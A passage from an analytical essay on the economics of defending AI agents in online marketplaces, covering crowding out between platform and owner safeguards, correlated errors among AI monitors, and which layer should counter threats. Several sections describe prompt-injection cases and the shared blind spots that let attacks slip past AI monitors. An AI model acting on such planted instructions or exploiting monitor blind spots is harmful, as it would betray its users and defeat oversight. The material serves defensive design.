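Automation doesn't always have this effect. It also makes other victims easier to find, which should increase diversion, according to Hui-Wen and Png's result. Diversion depends on whether the attacker still has something scarce to allocate. Sending a message uses almost no resources, but a long negotiation uses computing time, and stolen money has to pass through bank accounts that the fraudster can't replace indefinitely. Writing a new attack also takes effort, and attackers will aim it at the agents that bring in the most money. If most agents running one model become resistant,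 attackers may write their next injection for another model, even if they then send it to everyone.

An attacker who tries every target is also likely to run into hidden detectors. If 3% of agents carry a detector and the attacker targets 500 agents, the chance of avoiding every detector is less than one in a million. But the other 97% of agents benefit only if someone collects the warning and passes it on.

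### Bono's two inefficiencies

In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono argues that defenders spend too much on private defence and too little on pooling warnings. His formal model has one attacker and one defender with N places to protect, such as an inbox, a payment account and a set of add-ons. It compares how much an extra unit of effort by each side changes the chance of a break-in. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for analysing warnings among those places, the ratio before either side invests is:

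R = αN / (D(1 + γ(N − 1)))

Here α is the effectiveness of the attacker's AI and D is the strength of the defender's. γ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much a warning in one place helps detection in the others. The attacker has the advantage when R is above 1. With α at 1, D at 2 and ten places to protect, R is 5 if γ is 0, meaning the defender never connects its warnings. R falls to about 0.9 if γ is 0.5, and to 0.5 if γ is 1. Connecting warnings can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage more than a large increase in the strength of each defence.

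Bono then extends the argument to many defenders. The attacker chooses the target with the highest expected value, so each defender overspends to avoid being that target. No single defender can detect a campaign that is visible only across many organisations. Defenders also free ride on one another's warnings, so they share too few of their own.

Bono says he has argued for these two results, not derived them from a model with many defenders. The case for pooling rests on familiar reasoning about public goods and seems sound. The claim about overspending is weaker. He calls private defence a zero-sum contest, which would be true if the number of attacks were fixed. But most of the car thefts that Ford's program prevented in Mexico did not reappear in the neighbouring states. In Shavell's model, spending on visible protection can also be too low.

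A buyer's agent that sees one strange listing can't tell whether it is a mistake or part of a coordinated attack, but this can become clear when fifty agents report the same wording to one place within a week. Mexico's insurers already do something similar. Their industry-funded association automatically adds every theft reported to its members to a shared database, which has become the police's main source for the number plates of stolen cars. Because reporting is automatic, it doesn't depend on each company deciding that a report is worth the effort.

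A marketplace could collect reports from its own agents in this way and pay for the work from its fees. But a marketplace acting alone has the same incentive as a single owner, because driving a fraudster to a rival site solves its own problem. For this reason, Gonzalez-Navarro suggests making higher levels of government responsible for highly mobile crimes. For agents, the same reasoning favours a body that several marketplaces fund together. That body would have to check the reports it received, because sellers could file false ones to get competitors blocked on all of those marketplaces at once.

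### When displacement outweighs free riding

Whether a safeguard benefits owners as a group depends on how it affects the owners who don't buy it. Suppose a $300 safeguard saves its owner $500 but diverts attacks that cost other owners $400. She will buy it, although it leaves the group $200 worse off. If it also stops her agent from passing on attacks that would have cost others $350, the group gains $150 instead. A $300 safeguard that saved her only $200, diverted nothing and prevented the same $350 of harm to others would leave the group $250 better off, but she wouldn't buy it because it would cost her more than it saved her.

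| Threat or safeguard | Effect of one owner's protection on others | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster picks a few rich targets and can see their defences | He moves on to them | Too much protection |
| A planted review reaches every visiting agent | Little, unless enough agents resist that he gives up | Slightly too little |
| An attack copies itself from agent to agent | They meet fewer infected agents | Too little |
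| Hidden detectors report attacks to everyone | They face fewer attacks | Far too little |

Displacement is therefore mainly a concern for banks and large traders, whose agents control enough money for attackers to target them individually. Among ordinary operators, free riding and neglect look like more serious problems. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations had the sandbox turned on, and some probably would have if operators were competing to be the harder target.

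If every copy of a program is protected, nobody can opt out and attackers have no weaker copy to turn to. Field, a researcher at Britain's Home Office, similarly argued that governments should require built-in security in all cars, because owners bear too little of the cost of theft to buy enough security themselves. A secure default in an agent program would have much the same effect without a law, although attackers could still attack a different program instead.

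## Complementarity and crowding out between layers

Suppose the phone marketplace improves its protection by scanning every listing, recovering some stolen payments and handling complaints within an hour. Some owners may decide that their agents no longer need a sandbox. Others may install a tool that reports suspicious sellers, because the marketplace will now act on the reports. Its members' safety therefore depends on how owners respond as well as on what the marketplace spends.

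Economists had mostly studied private protection that replaces policing. *Private protection and public policing* (Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues, 2021) looked at protection that needs the police to work. Window bars work without a police response, but a home alarm connected to a police station is nearly useless if no officer responds. This happened during the 2015 gem theft in London's Hatton Garden, when the police dismissed the alarm. A hidden LoJack transmitter also depends on the police.

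### How the model works

In a 2015 draft paper's model, the government first chooses a level of public protection, u. Households then decide whether to pay for a safeguard, and potential thieves decide whether to steal. The cost of committing a crime differs from thief to thief, and each steals only if he expects to take more than his cost.

A safeguard costs F and reduces the share of a household's wealth that a thief can take. Let Δ(u) be the reduction in that share per theft, p the chance of a theft and w the household's wealth. The household buys the safeguard if:

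p × Δ(u) × w > F

Wealthier households buy first because they have more to lose. More public protection can change their decision through Δ and through p.

Suppose first that the chance of a theft stays the same. If Δ rises with u, the safeguard and public protection are gross complements, as with an alarm and the police. If Δ falls as u rises, they are gross substitutes, as with a safeguard that mainly protects things the police can now recover anyway.

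But policing also makes theft less common, which lowers the value of every safeguard. With this effect included, a safeguard is a net complement only if Δ rises by a larger percentage than p falls. As long as policing reduces crime, gross substitutes are therefore always net substitutes, while gross complements can be either net complements or net substitutes.

Window bars are a borderline case. In the draft, they save the same amount per burglary regardless of the number of police, so the gross relationship is neutral. But they lose value as burglaries become rarer, and some households switch to alarms, which cost more but have become more useful. In the model, the poorest households buy nothing, the next group buys bars, the next buys an alarm and the richest buy both, so better policing mostly changes the choices of the middle groups.

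### A sandbox and a reporting tool

The same calculation works for a buyer's agent. Suppose that on a weak platform, an attack costs an unprotected agent's owner $60. A sandbox reduces this loss to $20, but a reporting tool reduces it only to $55 because the platform ignores most reports.

The platform then starts recovering a quarter of what an attacker takes, so the loss per attack falls to $45 without protection and $15 with a sandbox. It also starts freezing suspicious payments when an agent reports them quickly, so an owner with the reporting tool loses only $15. These improvements reduce the sandbox's saving per attack from $40 to $30 and raise the tool's from $5 to $30, which makes the sandbox a gross substitute for the platform's protection and the tool a gross complement.

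What each is worth to the owner also depends on the chance of an attack:

| Safeguard | Weak platform, 50% chance of attack | Strong platform, 10% chance | Strong platform, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | $20 | $3 | $1.50 |
| Reporting tool | $2.50 | $3 | $1.50 |

The tool saves six times as much per attack as before. It is worth slightly more than it was if attacks become five times rarer, but less if they become ten times rarer, even though it works just as well. Its value is unchanged when the chance of an attack is about 8.3%.

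These values apply to each safeguard on its own. An owner who bought both on the strong platform couldn't save $60 per attack, because she stands to lose only $45. Hickey and colleagues' model also allows for this overlap between bars and alarms.

If a sandbox costs $10 a year, including the trouble of using it, the owner will buy one on the weak platform and drop it on the strong one. This crowding out can leave her much better off. On the weak platform, her yearly cost is $20, with $10 for the sandbox and $10 in expected losses. On the strong platform, with a 10% chance of attack, she expects to lose $4.50 with no protection of her own.

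An owner's sandbox can also protect other people, for instance by stopping a self-copying attack from spreading. If she drops it, she saves $10 and loses $3 of protection herself, but strangers may lose much more, and she has no reason to count their loss in her decision.

A less obvious problem with the reporting tool is that complaints can fall faster than attacks do. Suppose the tool costs $2 and the chance of attack falls to 5%. Owners will stop paying for the tool, and the platform will receive fewer complaints, both because there are fewer attacks and because fewer owners have the tool. If the platform treats the whole drop in complaints as an improvement in safety, it may miss the start of the next wave of attacks.

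### What happened when policing changed

It is hard to measure how policing affects private security because crime affects both. A town with a lot of burglary may hire more police and more private guards. Hiring one could then appear to encourage hiring the other, even if each guard takes the place of an officer.

To get around this, Mongrain and Pazzona (2026), in *Private and Public Security*, used the austerity cuts to police forces in England and Wales between 2009 and 2019, which were much deeper in some areas than in others. They compared police staffing with licences for private security workers. To isolate changes in policing that did not come from local crime, they used two sources of police funding, national grants and the council tax precept (a charge added to local property tax).

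Each police officer lost led to 0.52 more private security licences. For every £1 saved on officers, people and firms spent about an extra £0.41 on private security. Most of the new guards did work similar to police work.

This is substantial crowding out, although the estimate relies on the assumption that the two funding sources affect private security only through police numbers. This assumption seems more plausible for national grants than for the precept. Local officials might raise the precept because residents feel unsafe, and shops might hire guards for the same reason.

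The guards were also an imperfect replacement for the police. Mongrain and Pazzona found that the police reduced every type of crime, while private security reduced only property crime. Adding officers and guards together would therefore overstate the remaining protection, especially against violence. Similarly, a spending cap inside the buyer's agent can partly replace a platform's payment checks, but it can't reveal that one fraudster controls forty sellers' accounts.

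The average result does not hold in wealthier and more unequal areas, where private security increased with policing instead of replacing it. Hickey and colleagues' model suggests this may be because richer people buy the kinds of protection that work best with a police response. If operators behave similarly, a large trading firm might connect its monitoring to a better platform and benefit from both layers, while a hobbyist might turn off a filter and come to depend on the platform alone.

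While the police cuts show how people react to less public protection, *The effect of police on crime, disorder and victim precaution* (Vollaard and Koning, 2009) examines the effect of more. It uses a large Dutch survey that asked people about crime and their own precautions. Because the Dutch police funding formula sends more money where problems are greater, the study controls for the formula and uses the remaining differences in police numbers. More police led to less property crime, violence and disorder, and people took fewer precautions.

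Vollaard and Koning count the fall in precautions as a benefit of policing, because people had to spend less effort protecting themselves. Crime figures alone don't measure this benefit. Similarly, if a platform lets owners safely stop approving every purchase by hand, the effort they save is a benefit that counts of attacks alone don't measure.

According to Hickey and colleagues, *The Economic Epidemiology of Crime* (Philipson and Posner, 1996) found that the share of homes with burglar alarms fell significantly when public efforts against crime improved. This seems puzzling because an alarm is the standard example of protection that becomes more useful when the police respond better.

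The two facts are compatible if better policing cut burglary by a larger percentage than it raised what an alarm saved per burglary. Alarms would then be gross complements and net substitutes, like the reporting tool when the chance of attack falls to 5%. But the finding doesn't prove this, because some alarms only sound a siren to scare the burglar away, and those depend less on the police.

Reporting a crime seems to behave more like a complement. In *Police infrastructure, police performance, and crime*, Facchetti (2025) studied the closure of more than 70% of London's police stations. Officers from the closed stations moved to the remaining ones, and the total number of officers stayed the same. Facchetti compared police records and survey answers from people who lived at different distances from a station, and found that living further away made people less likely to report crimes and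 less confident in the police. The police also became less effective, and violent crime increased.

Areas near the surviving stations gained from more officers, but violent crime still rose overall. Victims elsewhere had more reason to protect themselves and less reason to help the police. Cutting public protection can therefore increase private spending on guards and locks while reducing the information the police rely on.

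Cook and MacDonald argue that victims already have too little reason to cooperate with the police, because the public usually gains more from their cooperation than they do. Insurance helps when it requires victims to report a theft before making a claim. A marketplace could similarly refund a buyer's $240 only after she reports what went wrong, which would also give it information about the seller.

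### Attacks that return when owners relax

The sandbox calculation assumed that the platform sets the chance of attack, but attackers also respond to what owners do. If owners remove their sandboxes because attacks have become rare, each successful attack brings in more money, and attacking becomes attractive again.

Philipson and Posner compare this process to an epidemic. People take more care to avoid infection when a disease is spreading, which slows it down, and less care when it recedes. They argue that crime can rise and fall in cycles for the same reason, and that victims' responses can offset public spending on crime control. There may even be a "natural" rate of crime that the authorities find difficult to change.

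On the strong platform, a $10 sandbox that saves $30 per attack is worth buying only if the chance of attack is above a third. Suppose the chance first falls to 10% and every owner drops the sandbox. Attackers then find easier targets and start to return. If the chance of attack rose past a third, owners would install sandboxes again, which would slow the rise. Owners' reactions to risk therefore limit how far the chance of attack can climb, but they may also undo part of the platform's original improvement.

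On the weak platform, where a sandbox saved $40, owners would have bought one once the chance of attack exceeded 25%. The strong platform reduces the loss from each attack, so owners tolerate more attacks before protecting themselves. Hickey and colleagues recognise an extreme version of this, in which households cut back so much on their own protection that theft becomes more profitable than it was before the extra policing, but they exclude it from their model as unrealistic.

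It may be more realistic for some platform policies. A marketplace that freezes a payment reduces both the owner's loss and the attacker's gain. If it instead refunds the owner from its own funds and never recovers the money, it reduces only the owner's loss. The owner then has less reason to protect her agent, and stealing from it is just as profitable. Refunding owners only if they had basic safeguards in place would avoid much of this problem.

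The speed of this cycle also matters. A household needs time to notice a rise in burglary and fit new locks, whereas an operator that learned about attacks could switch a sandbox back on in minutes. But an attacker can contact thousands of agents in that time, so the platform would do more good by warning owners early than by reassuring them that attacks have become rare.

### Private lawsuits and official penalties

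Enforcement layers can also crowd one another out. American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters, in addition to any action by the government. Officials may do more or less enforcement themselves when citizens sue.

*Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that private lawsuits both complemented and crowded out public enforcement, leading to more official monitoring but significantly fewer official sanctions. A simple comparison would be misleading because a badly polluting factory attracts both lawsuits and inspectors, so the study used information connected with the courts to isolate the effect of the lawsuits.

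An earlier model helps explain the fall in sanctions. In *Pollution abatement with limited enforcement power and citizen suits* (Langpap, 2007), a regulator with limited powers uses them fully when a polluter can expect only a small penalty from a private suit, but relies more on private suits as that expected penalty rises. This may be sensible if it frees officials to pursue polluters whom nobody else is suing. One possible explanation for the extra monitoring is that officials learn from lawsuits where to look.

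Marketplaces and regulators could affect each other in a similar way. Suppose a fraudulent seller faces a 5% chance of a $10,000 fine, an expected penalty of $500. The marketplace then starts removing fraudsters and catches 20% of them, but a removed seller can open a new account for $20, so removal adds only $4 to the expected penalty. If the regulator regards removal as punishment enough and fines only 3% of fraudsters, the expected penalty falls to $304, even though more sellers get caught.

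The marketplace's records could have had the opposite effect by making cases easier for the regulator to prove. That would require the marketplace to pass on its evidence when it removes a seller, and the regulator to judge whether the removal really hurt the seller. Signed records that give reports weight inside a marketplace would also help here, if courts accepted them.

Private protection can also weaken support for enforcement. Hickey and colleagues cite Helsley and Strange, who argue that private policing moves crime to other targets and reduces total spending on traditional policing. The largest traders on a platform often have the most influence over it. Once they have built their own good defences, they may stop pressing the platform to protect everyone else.

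### When one owner's alarm delays help for others

Protection that complements enforcement can still harm people who don't have it. In *Economist says private security systems bar others from protection* (2021), Ross Hickey explains that alarms draw the police to the homes that have them, even when the alarm is false. Officers answering those alarms are unavailable for calls that may be more urgent. So households with alarms get more police time, though everyone pays for it.

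Hickey doubts that a bigger police budget would solve this, since the police would also spend part of the extra time responding to alarms. He suggests that cities may need to fund the police differently.

Automatic reporting tools could do the same to a complaints desk. Suppose its staff can review 100 complaints a day and receive 100. Some operators then install tools that add another 150 a day. If the staff pick complaints at random, they will reach only 40% of them. A buyer who wrote to the marketplace herself would have a 60% chance of getting no answer that day, even if her complaint is more serious than any of the automatic ones.

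Charging a small fee for each rejected report would give tool users a reason to screen their complaints first. A reliability score like Ye and Steinhardt's would also give less weight to reports from tools that are often wrong. The marketplace could reserve some staff time for reports from people without tools. It shouldn't simply discourage automatic reports, because they may be the quickest way to detect an attack that affects thousands of agents.

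### When a planner should hold back

Hickey and colleagues find that, depending on what a government can control, it might deliberately provide less public protection because private protection is too low.

In their main model, households buy too little protection because they ignore its effect on thieves. Suppose, for example, that a sandbox costs $3.50 instead of $10. On the strong platform, with a 10% chance of attack, an owner who buys one alone reduces their expected loss by $3, so nobody buys one and each owner expects to lose $4.50. If every agent had a sandbox, attackers would take $15 per attack instead of $45. In the model, the number of thieves is proportional to the average amount they can take, so the chance of attack would fall to about 3.3%. Each owner would then pay $3.50 for the sandbox and expect to lose $0.50, a total of $4 instead of $4.50.

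A government that could subsidise private protection would correct this directly and then choose the level of policing on its merits. If policing is the only thing it controls, it has to consider how households will respond. This creates two opposing effects:

- **Manipulation.** The government can use policing to change what households buy. If policing and private protection are net complements, it has a reason to provide extra policing, because this encourages people to protect themselves. If they are net substitutes, it has a reason to provide less.
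- **Compensation.** The government can adjust policing to allow for the protection that households failed to buy. With net substitutes, policing does the most for people without protection, and there are too many of them, so more policing is worthwhile. With net complements, it mainly helps people who have protection, and there are too few of them to justify as much.

The two effects oppose each other in both cases. Hickey and colleagues conclude that manipulation is stronger, so the government should oversupply policing that encourages private protection and undersupply policing that displaces it. However, they show this only with a linear approximation. The conclusion is less secure when private protection responds little to policing, or when policing is especially valuable to people without protection.

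It also reverses when people buy too much protection, which they may do to divert attackers to other targets. The government should then discourage private spending by providing more policing that replaces private protection and less that encourages it. For example, if a marketplace's biggest traders are competing to be the hardest target, the marketplace might offer them all strong shared protection so that they can stop.

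For most platforms, the more important difference is that they can use more than one instrument. In the $10 sandbox example, suppose the platform's improvements cost $5 per operator each year, and each missing sandbox causes an average of $12 of harm to other people because attacks spread from the unprotected agent. For simplicity, the chance of attack on the improved platform stays at 10% in either case.

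| Arrangement | Sandbox | Operator's expected loss | Platform improvements | Harm to others | Total per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak platform, operators choose sandboxes | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $20 |
| Strong platform, operators drop sandboxes | $0 | $4.50 | $5 | $12 | $21.50 |
| Strong platform requires sandboxes | $10 | $1.50 | $5 | $0 | $16.50 |

If the platform can only choose whether to improve its protections, it should keep them weak, because stronger ones would lead operators to drop sandboxes that protect others. If it can also set an entry standard, it should improve its protections and require the sandbox, which addresses the problem directly without deliberately leaving members exposed.

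Operators may not welcome that rule. If each pays its share of the improvements, its own yearly cost is $9.50 without the sandbox and $16.50 with it. A marketplace that competes for members therefore has a reason to offer the strong platform without the rule, especially if the harm falls on people who trade elsewhere. Those people could then be worse off than if the marketplace had done nothing.

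*Private Protection Against Crime and Public Policing* (Friehe and Mungan, 2022) compares the level of policing that voters choose with the level that would be best for property owners as a group. In a society where the typical voter owns less than the average, voters choose too much policing if policing and private protection are substitutes, and too little if they are complements. This is the opposite of what Hickey and colleagues recommend, although Friehe and Mungan show that their own result can reverse when offenders' welfare also counts.

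A likely explanation is that people with modest property rely on the police for basic protection, while the rich gain more from police who respond to their alarms. Platforms don't usually hold elections, but one that tried to please its typical small user might offer generous refunds and neglect the evidence systems that large operators' monitoring tools need. A platform that depended on fees from a few large traders might do the reverse.

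### Would operators of AI agents respond the same way?

None of these studies observed operators of AI agents. The prediction that operators will take fewer precautions on well-guarded platforms is based on the model and on how householders and businesses respond to the police. There are reasons to expect operators to respond more strongly than those groups, and reasons to expect them to respond less.

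Stronger platform protection can crowd out users' own safeguards only if they have some. Hobbyists like the OpenClaw users who left the sandbox off have little to cut, so for them it would probably be close to a pure gain. Crowding out is a greater danger among firms that already pay for sandboxes, filters and human approval.

Default settings also weaken the response. In the model, owners weigh costs and benefits each time conditions change, but an owner who never changes the defaults will keep the same safeguards whatever the platform does.

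An agent that works in several places has a further reason to keep its safeguards, because it may visit a guarded marketplace and an unguarded web page within the same minute. Suppose the buyer's agent also faces a 30% chance of attack through her email, where a sandbox saves $40 per attack and so is worth another $12 a year. When the marketplace improves, the sandbox's total value falls from $32 to $15, which still exceeds its $10 cost.

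However, the owner can easily lower her agent's protection in one place only, whereas a household can't take down its window bars just for the hour that a police car is parked outside. She could let the agent run without a sandbox, or buy without her approval, whenever it visits the trusted marketplace. An attack that got past the marketplace's scan could then reach the files and passwords that the sandbox protects elsewhere.

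Safeguards for agents can also be more annoying than locks. An owner tired of approving commands might be looking for a reason to stop, and a platform's promise to check every payment would give them one.

Anthropic gave Claude wider access as failures became less likely, which suggests that this kind of relaxation can happen. This is only an analogy, because Anthropic was responding to more reliable models, not to a stronger platform. But it shows an expert operator using a safety improvement partly to take on more risk.

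Agents themselves may respond very little, as in the simulated town where they kept complaining to a cheating host. So whether reporting tools act as complements in practice could depend on how closely their owners watch the results.

How much a second layer adds also depends on whether both layers miss the same attacks. Suppose a marketplace's scan and the filter in a buyer's agent each catch 80 of every 100 hidden instructions on its own. If the scan runs first, 20 instructions reach the agent. If the filter catches 80% of those, it stops another 16 and four get through. But if the scan and filter use the same model and miss the same wording, the filter stops none of the 20.

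In the model, the filter's saving per remaining attack is unchanged in the first case and zero in the second. An owner who knows only that both defences score 80% can't tell which case she is in. A marketplace could help by publishing what its scan is designed to catch, though it would have to avoid showing attackers what the scan misses.

The effect of some common platform measures is easier to predict:

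| Platform measure | Safeguard in or around the agent | Saving per remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| Holding or recovering payments | Spending limit | Falls, because less money is at risk |
| Scanning listings | Filter that fails on different attacks | Stays about the same |
| Scanning listings | Filter that fails on the same attacks | Falls, possibly to zero |
| Acting quickly on complaints | Tool that detects and reports fraud | Rises |
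| Issuing verifiable identities | Software that checks a seller's identity before paying | Rises |

The last two measures are the most likely to be net complements, because the safeguards do little without them. Even these will lose value if the platform makes attacks rare enough.

A marketplace could test the prediction by randomly assigning new operators to three groups. The first would get ordinary scanning of the listings their agents read. The second would get stronger scanning without being told, and the third would get the stronger scanning and be told about it. The marketplace could then compare the spending limits and approval rules that operators in each group set in their accounts, and how often their agents followed harmless planted instructions.

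A difference between the first two groups would come mainly from operators noticing fewer attacks, while a difference between the last two would come from what the marketplace told operators. If the announcement alone led operators to drop safeguards, the marketplace could say less about its scanning. But some operators would then keep paying for safeguards they no longer needed, and attackers who didn't know about the scanning would be less likely to stay away.

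## Deciding which layer should handle which threat

A second layer of protection helps only if it stops attacks that the first one misses. Suppose the filter in the buyer's agent misses 20% of planted instructions and the phone marketplace's monitor misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 2% get past both. But if the filter misses everything that the monitor misses, 10% get past both, and the filter adds no protection.

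Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the phone market this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The correlation ρ can't exceed about 0.67 here, because even in the worst case the marketplace catches some attacks that the agent misses.

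Defence in depth means stacking imperfect protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which layers that fail independently lower the chance of a safety failure from one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Layers that fail together reduce the risk far less.

Independent layers also block more honest purchases, because a purchase goes through only if both layers allow it. If each layer wrongly blocks 5% of honest purchases, together they block almost 10% when their errors are independent, but only 5% when they block the same ones.

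### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Many filters and monitors are themselves AI models, so the benefit of a second layer depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer. It was also larger for more accurate models, even those from different developers, so models' errors may not become more independent as the models improve.

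Adding more models helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The panel did no better than its best member, except for a negligible difference on one test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

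None of those tasks involved stopping a dangerous action. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. One layer was a set of 174 written rules that matched patterns in an action's text. The others were AI judges that read the action and gave a verdict.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
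|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Using judges from different developers helped little. The median correlation between two judges was 0.34 or 0.43, depending on how Yang counted requests for human review. With a correlation that high, 6% to 7% of attacks in the phone market would get past both layers instead of 2%.

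A layer's score by itself was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the written rules' misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a panel of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but caught a few that the panels missed.

These results favour pairing an AI monitor with ordinary rules, but no attacker adapted to the defences. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of unfamiliar actions involving cloud systems. Yang detected no link between the errors of rules and judges, but the sample was too small to establish that they fail independently.

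AI judges may miss some of the same attacks because those attacks are hard for any model to spot. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of jailbreak defences, the difficulty of each case explained much of this overlap. Switching to another model wouldn't remove that part. The evidence for prompt injection is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found that some attack strategies worked across several model families, while other attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen failed against every closed model in their competition.

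### When the agent and the platform use the same model

If the buyer's agent and the marketplace's monitor run on the same model, an attacker can practise on that model until he finds wording that fools it, and that wording may then get past both layers. The monitor may also be too lenient, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors judge an action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

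Nagaraj and Lee show in a theoretical model that monitors built on one AI model share a blind spot that adding more copies can't remove. Using a monitor from another developer helps modestly. It helps more to add a check that doesn't depend on interpreting text, such as comparing the account number in a payment with the one the seller registered.

Human review of doubtful cases can also provide an independent check, but only if a reviewer is available. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. A marketplace that lets payments through before review should use the higher figure.

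### Five questions

Five questions can help decide which layer should take the lead against a threat:

1. Who can see the attack? An agent knows what its owner asked for, while a platform can compare thousands of accounts.
2. Who can act in time? Software can refuse a payment before the money leaves, but a court may need months.
3. Who bears the loss? Someone who doesn't bear it has little reason to prevent it, unless the law puts the cost on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.
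4. Does one weak agent endanger the rest? If it does, leaving protection to each owner's choice will leave everyone as exposed as the most careless owner.
5. Can the party in charge be trusted and held to account? The host of a platform may cheat, and may control the records that would prove it.

A party that can't see an attack, or can't act before the damage is done, shouldn't lead if another party can do both. Bad incentives are easier to fix, so they needn't rule a party out. A registry that loses nothing when its add-ons steal passwords can still be the right place to check those add-ons if the law makes it liable for careless checks. Similarly, a marketplace that might cheat can still police its sellers if the sellers keep signed receipts and can appeal to someone outside the company.

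Once a threat has a main layer of defense, the best backup is one that fails for different reasons. If the main layer is an AI filter, a second AI filter may add less protection than a spending limit, even if the filter does better on tests.

### A hidden instruction in a web page

Suppose the buyer's agent reads a phone review on a stranger's blog, and the page contains a hidden instruction to send her home address to the blog's owner. No marketplace governs the blog. Only the agent has access to both the page and the buyer's request, and it can stop the action before it does harm. The buyer also bears most of the loss. Her agent should therefore be the main defence, especially through permission limits that hold even if the model follows the instruction.

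The developer can help by closing off ways to leak data. An attacker can create a web address that includes the stolen information, so that just opening the address sends him the information. The Frontier Model Forum describes a safeguard that stops agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

A platform should do more when the instruction is in one of its own listings, because it can scan the listing once on behalf of all visitors. But the agent still needs to check what it reads. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, the social platform for agents, let people edit existing posts without logging in. An attacker could add an instruction after a post had passed a scan. If the instruction can also copy itself to other agents, the buyer no longer bears the whole loss, so platforms have good reason to require a sandbox.

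This defence is most likely to fail when the attacker asks for something the agent has permission to do. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a successful attack usually had to cause harm and stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, a marketing email told an agent to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this, and the owner wouldn't know she had anything to complain about. She could read the agent's full record of actions, but these records are often too long for people to check.

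### A malicious add-on in a shared marketplace

Suppose an add-on that compares phone prices also copies its users' files to its publisher. The registry that distributes the add-on can examine its code and the publisher's other uploads, and can block it for everyone at once. A single check by the registry also takes less work than having every user check separately.

The registry should therefore lead in screening add-ons. But its users bear most of the loss from malicious add-ons, and it may want to offer as many add-ons as possible, so it should be liable for harm from malicious ones that a reasonable check would have caught. One bad add-on can compromise every agent that installs it, so the registry should check add-ons from every publisher, not just those from volunteers.

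Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign each release so that agents can check where it came from. They also want registries to withdraw bad releases quickly, and agents to treat whatever an add-on returns as untrusted. The Frontier Model Forum describes using a sandbox to test add-ons from outside a vetted directory before they can access real data.

Updates are likely to be the weak point. A publisher could offer a harmless add-on, wait until thousands of people have installed it, and then release a malicious version with a valid signature. The registry needs to check new versions as carefully as the original, and owners should have to approve any new permissions.

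Checking may become harder as the number of add-ons grows. Reid and colleagues cite AISI research on servers that offer tools to agents, which found signs of AI authorship in 6% of cases in early 2025 and 62% a year later. Registries may turn to AI reviewers to keep up. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when one model writes, defends and tests software, it may overlook the same flaws at every stage. This is another reason to run an add-on in a sandbox and test what it does, as well as asking a model to read its code.

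### One operator with many fake agents

A seller could create dozens of fake buyers' agents to praise him, which is called a Sybil attack. If he has 20 genuine ratings that average three stars, and 80 fake agents each give him five, his average rises to 4.6. If the marketplace recognised that one person controlled all 80 and counted their ratings as one, his average would be 3.1.

Suppose 80 accounts submit fake ratings that give a seller on a marketplace a score of 4.6. A visiting agent sees only the score. The marketplace can also see that the accounts opened in the same week, share a payment card and have never rated anyone else, and it can discard their ratings before it publishes a score. The marketplace should therefore be the main defence against fake ratings. Because these ratings distort everyone's choices, its rules should cover every account that can submit a rating.

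A marketplace may earn fees from the sales that fake ratings attract, so an outside auditor could create some fake accounts to test whether the marketplace finds them.

The marketplace also needs help identifying agents that share an owner. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly one for every 88 agents. It would be unwise to treat each agent's rating as an independent opinion, though the ratio doesn't prove fraud, since a person may have good reasons to run many agents. An identity scheme could show that two agents have the same owner without revealing the owner's name.

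A simpler remedy is to accept ratings only after a completed purchase. If the marketplace charged a $12 fee on each sale, 80 fake ratings would cost the seller $960, even if he bought his own phones and got the rest of his money back.

Both remedies could still fail if the ratings really did come from different people. The seller might pay strangers to pass identity checks, or hijack honest owners' agents. The marketplace would then have to rely on patterns of behavior, and might penalize a seller who just has many enthusiastic customers. It should hold back suspicious ratings while it investigates, and let the seller appeal.

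### Fraud across several platforms with no known owner

Suppose an agent uses stolen identities to sell nonexistent phones on ten marketplaces and cheats eight buyers on each. The 80 buyers lose $19,200 in total. Each marketplace investigates a seller only after 20 complaints, so none of them investigates this one.

No single party can both detect this attack and stop it. Each buyer knows about one sale, and each marketplace knows about eight. A body that collected all 80 complaints could detect the fraud, but it couldn't make a bank reveal who received the money. The police could force the bank to reveal this, but perhaps not before the money had moved.

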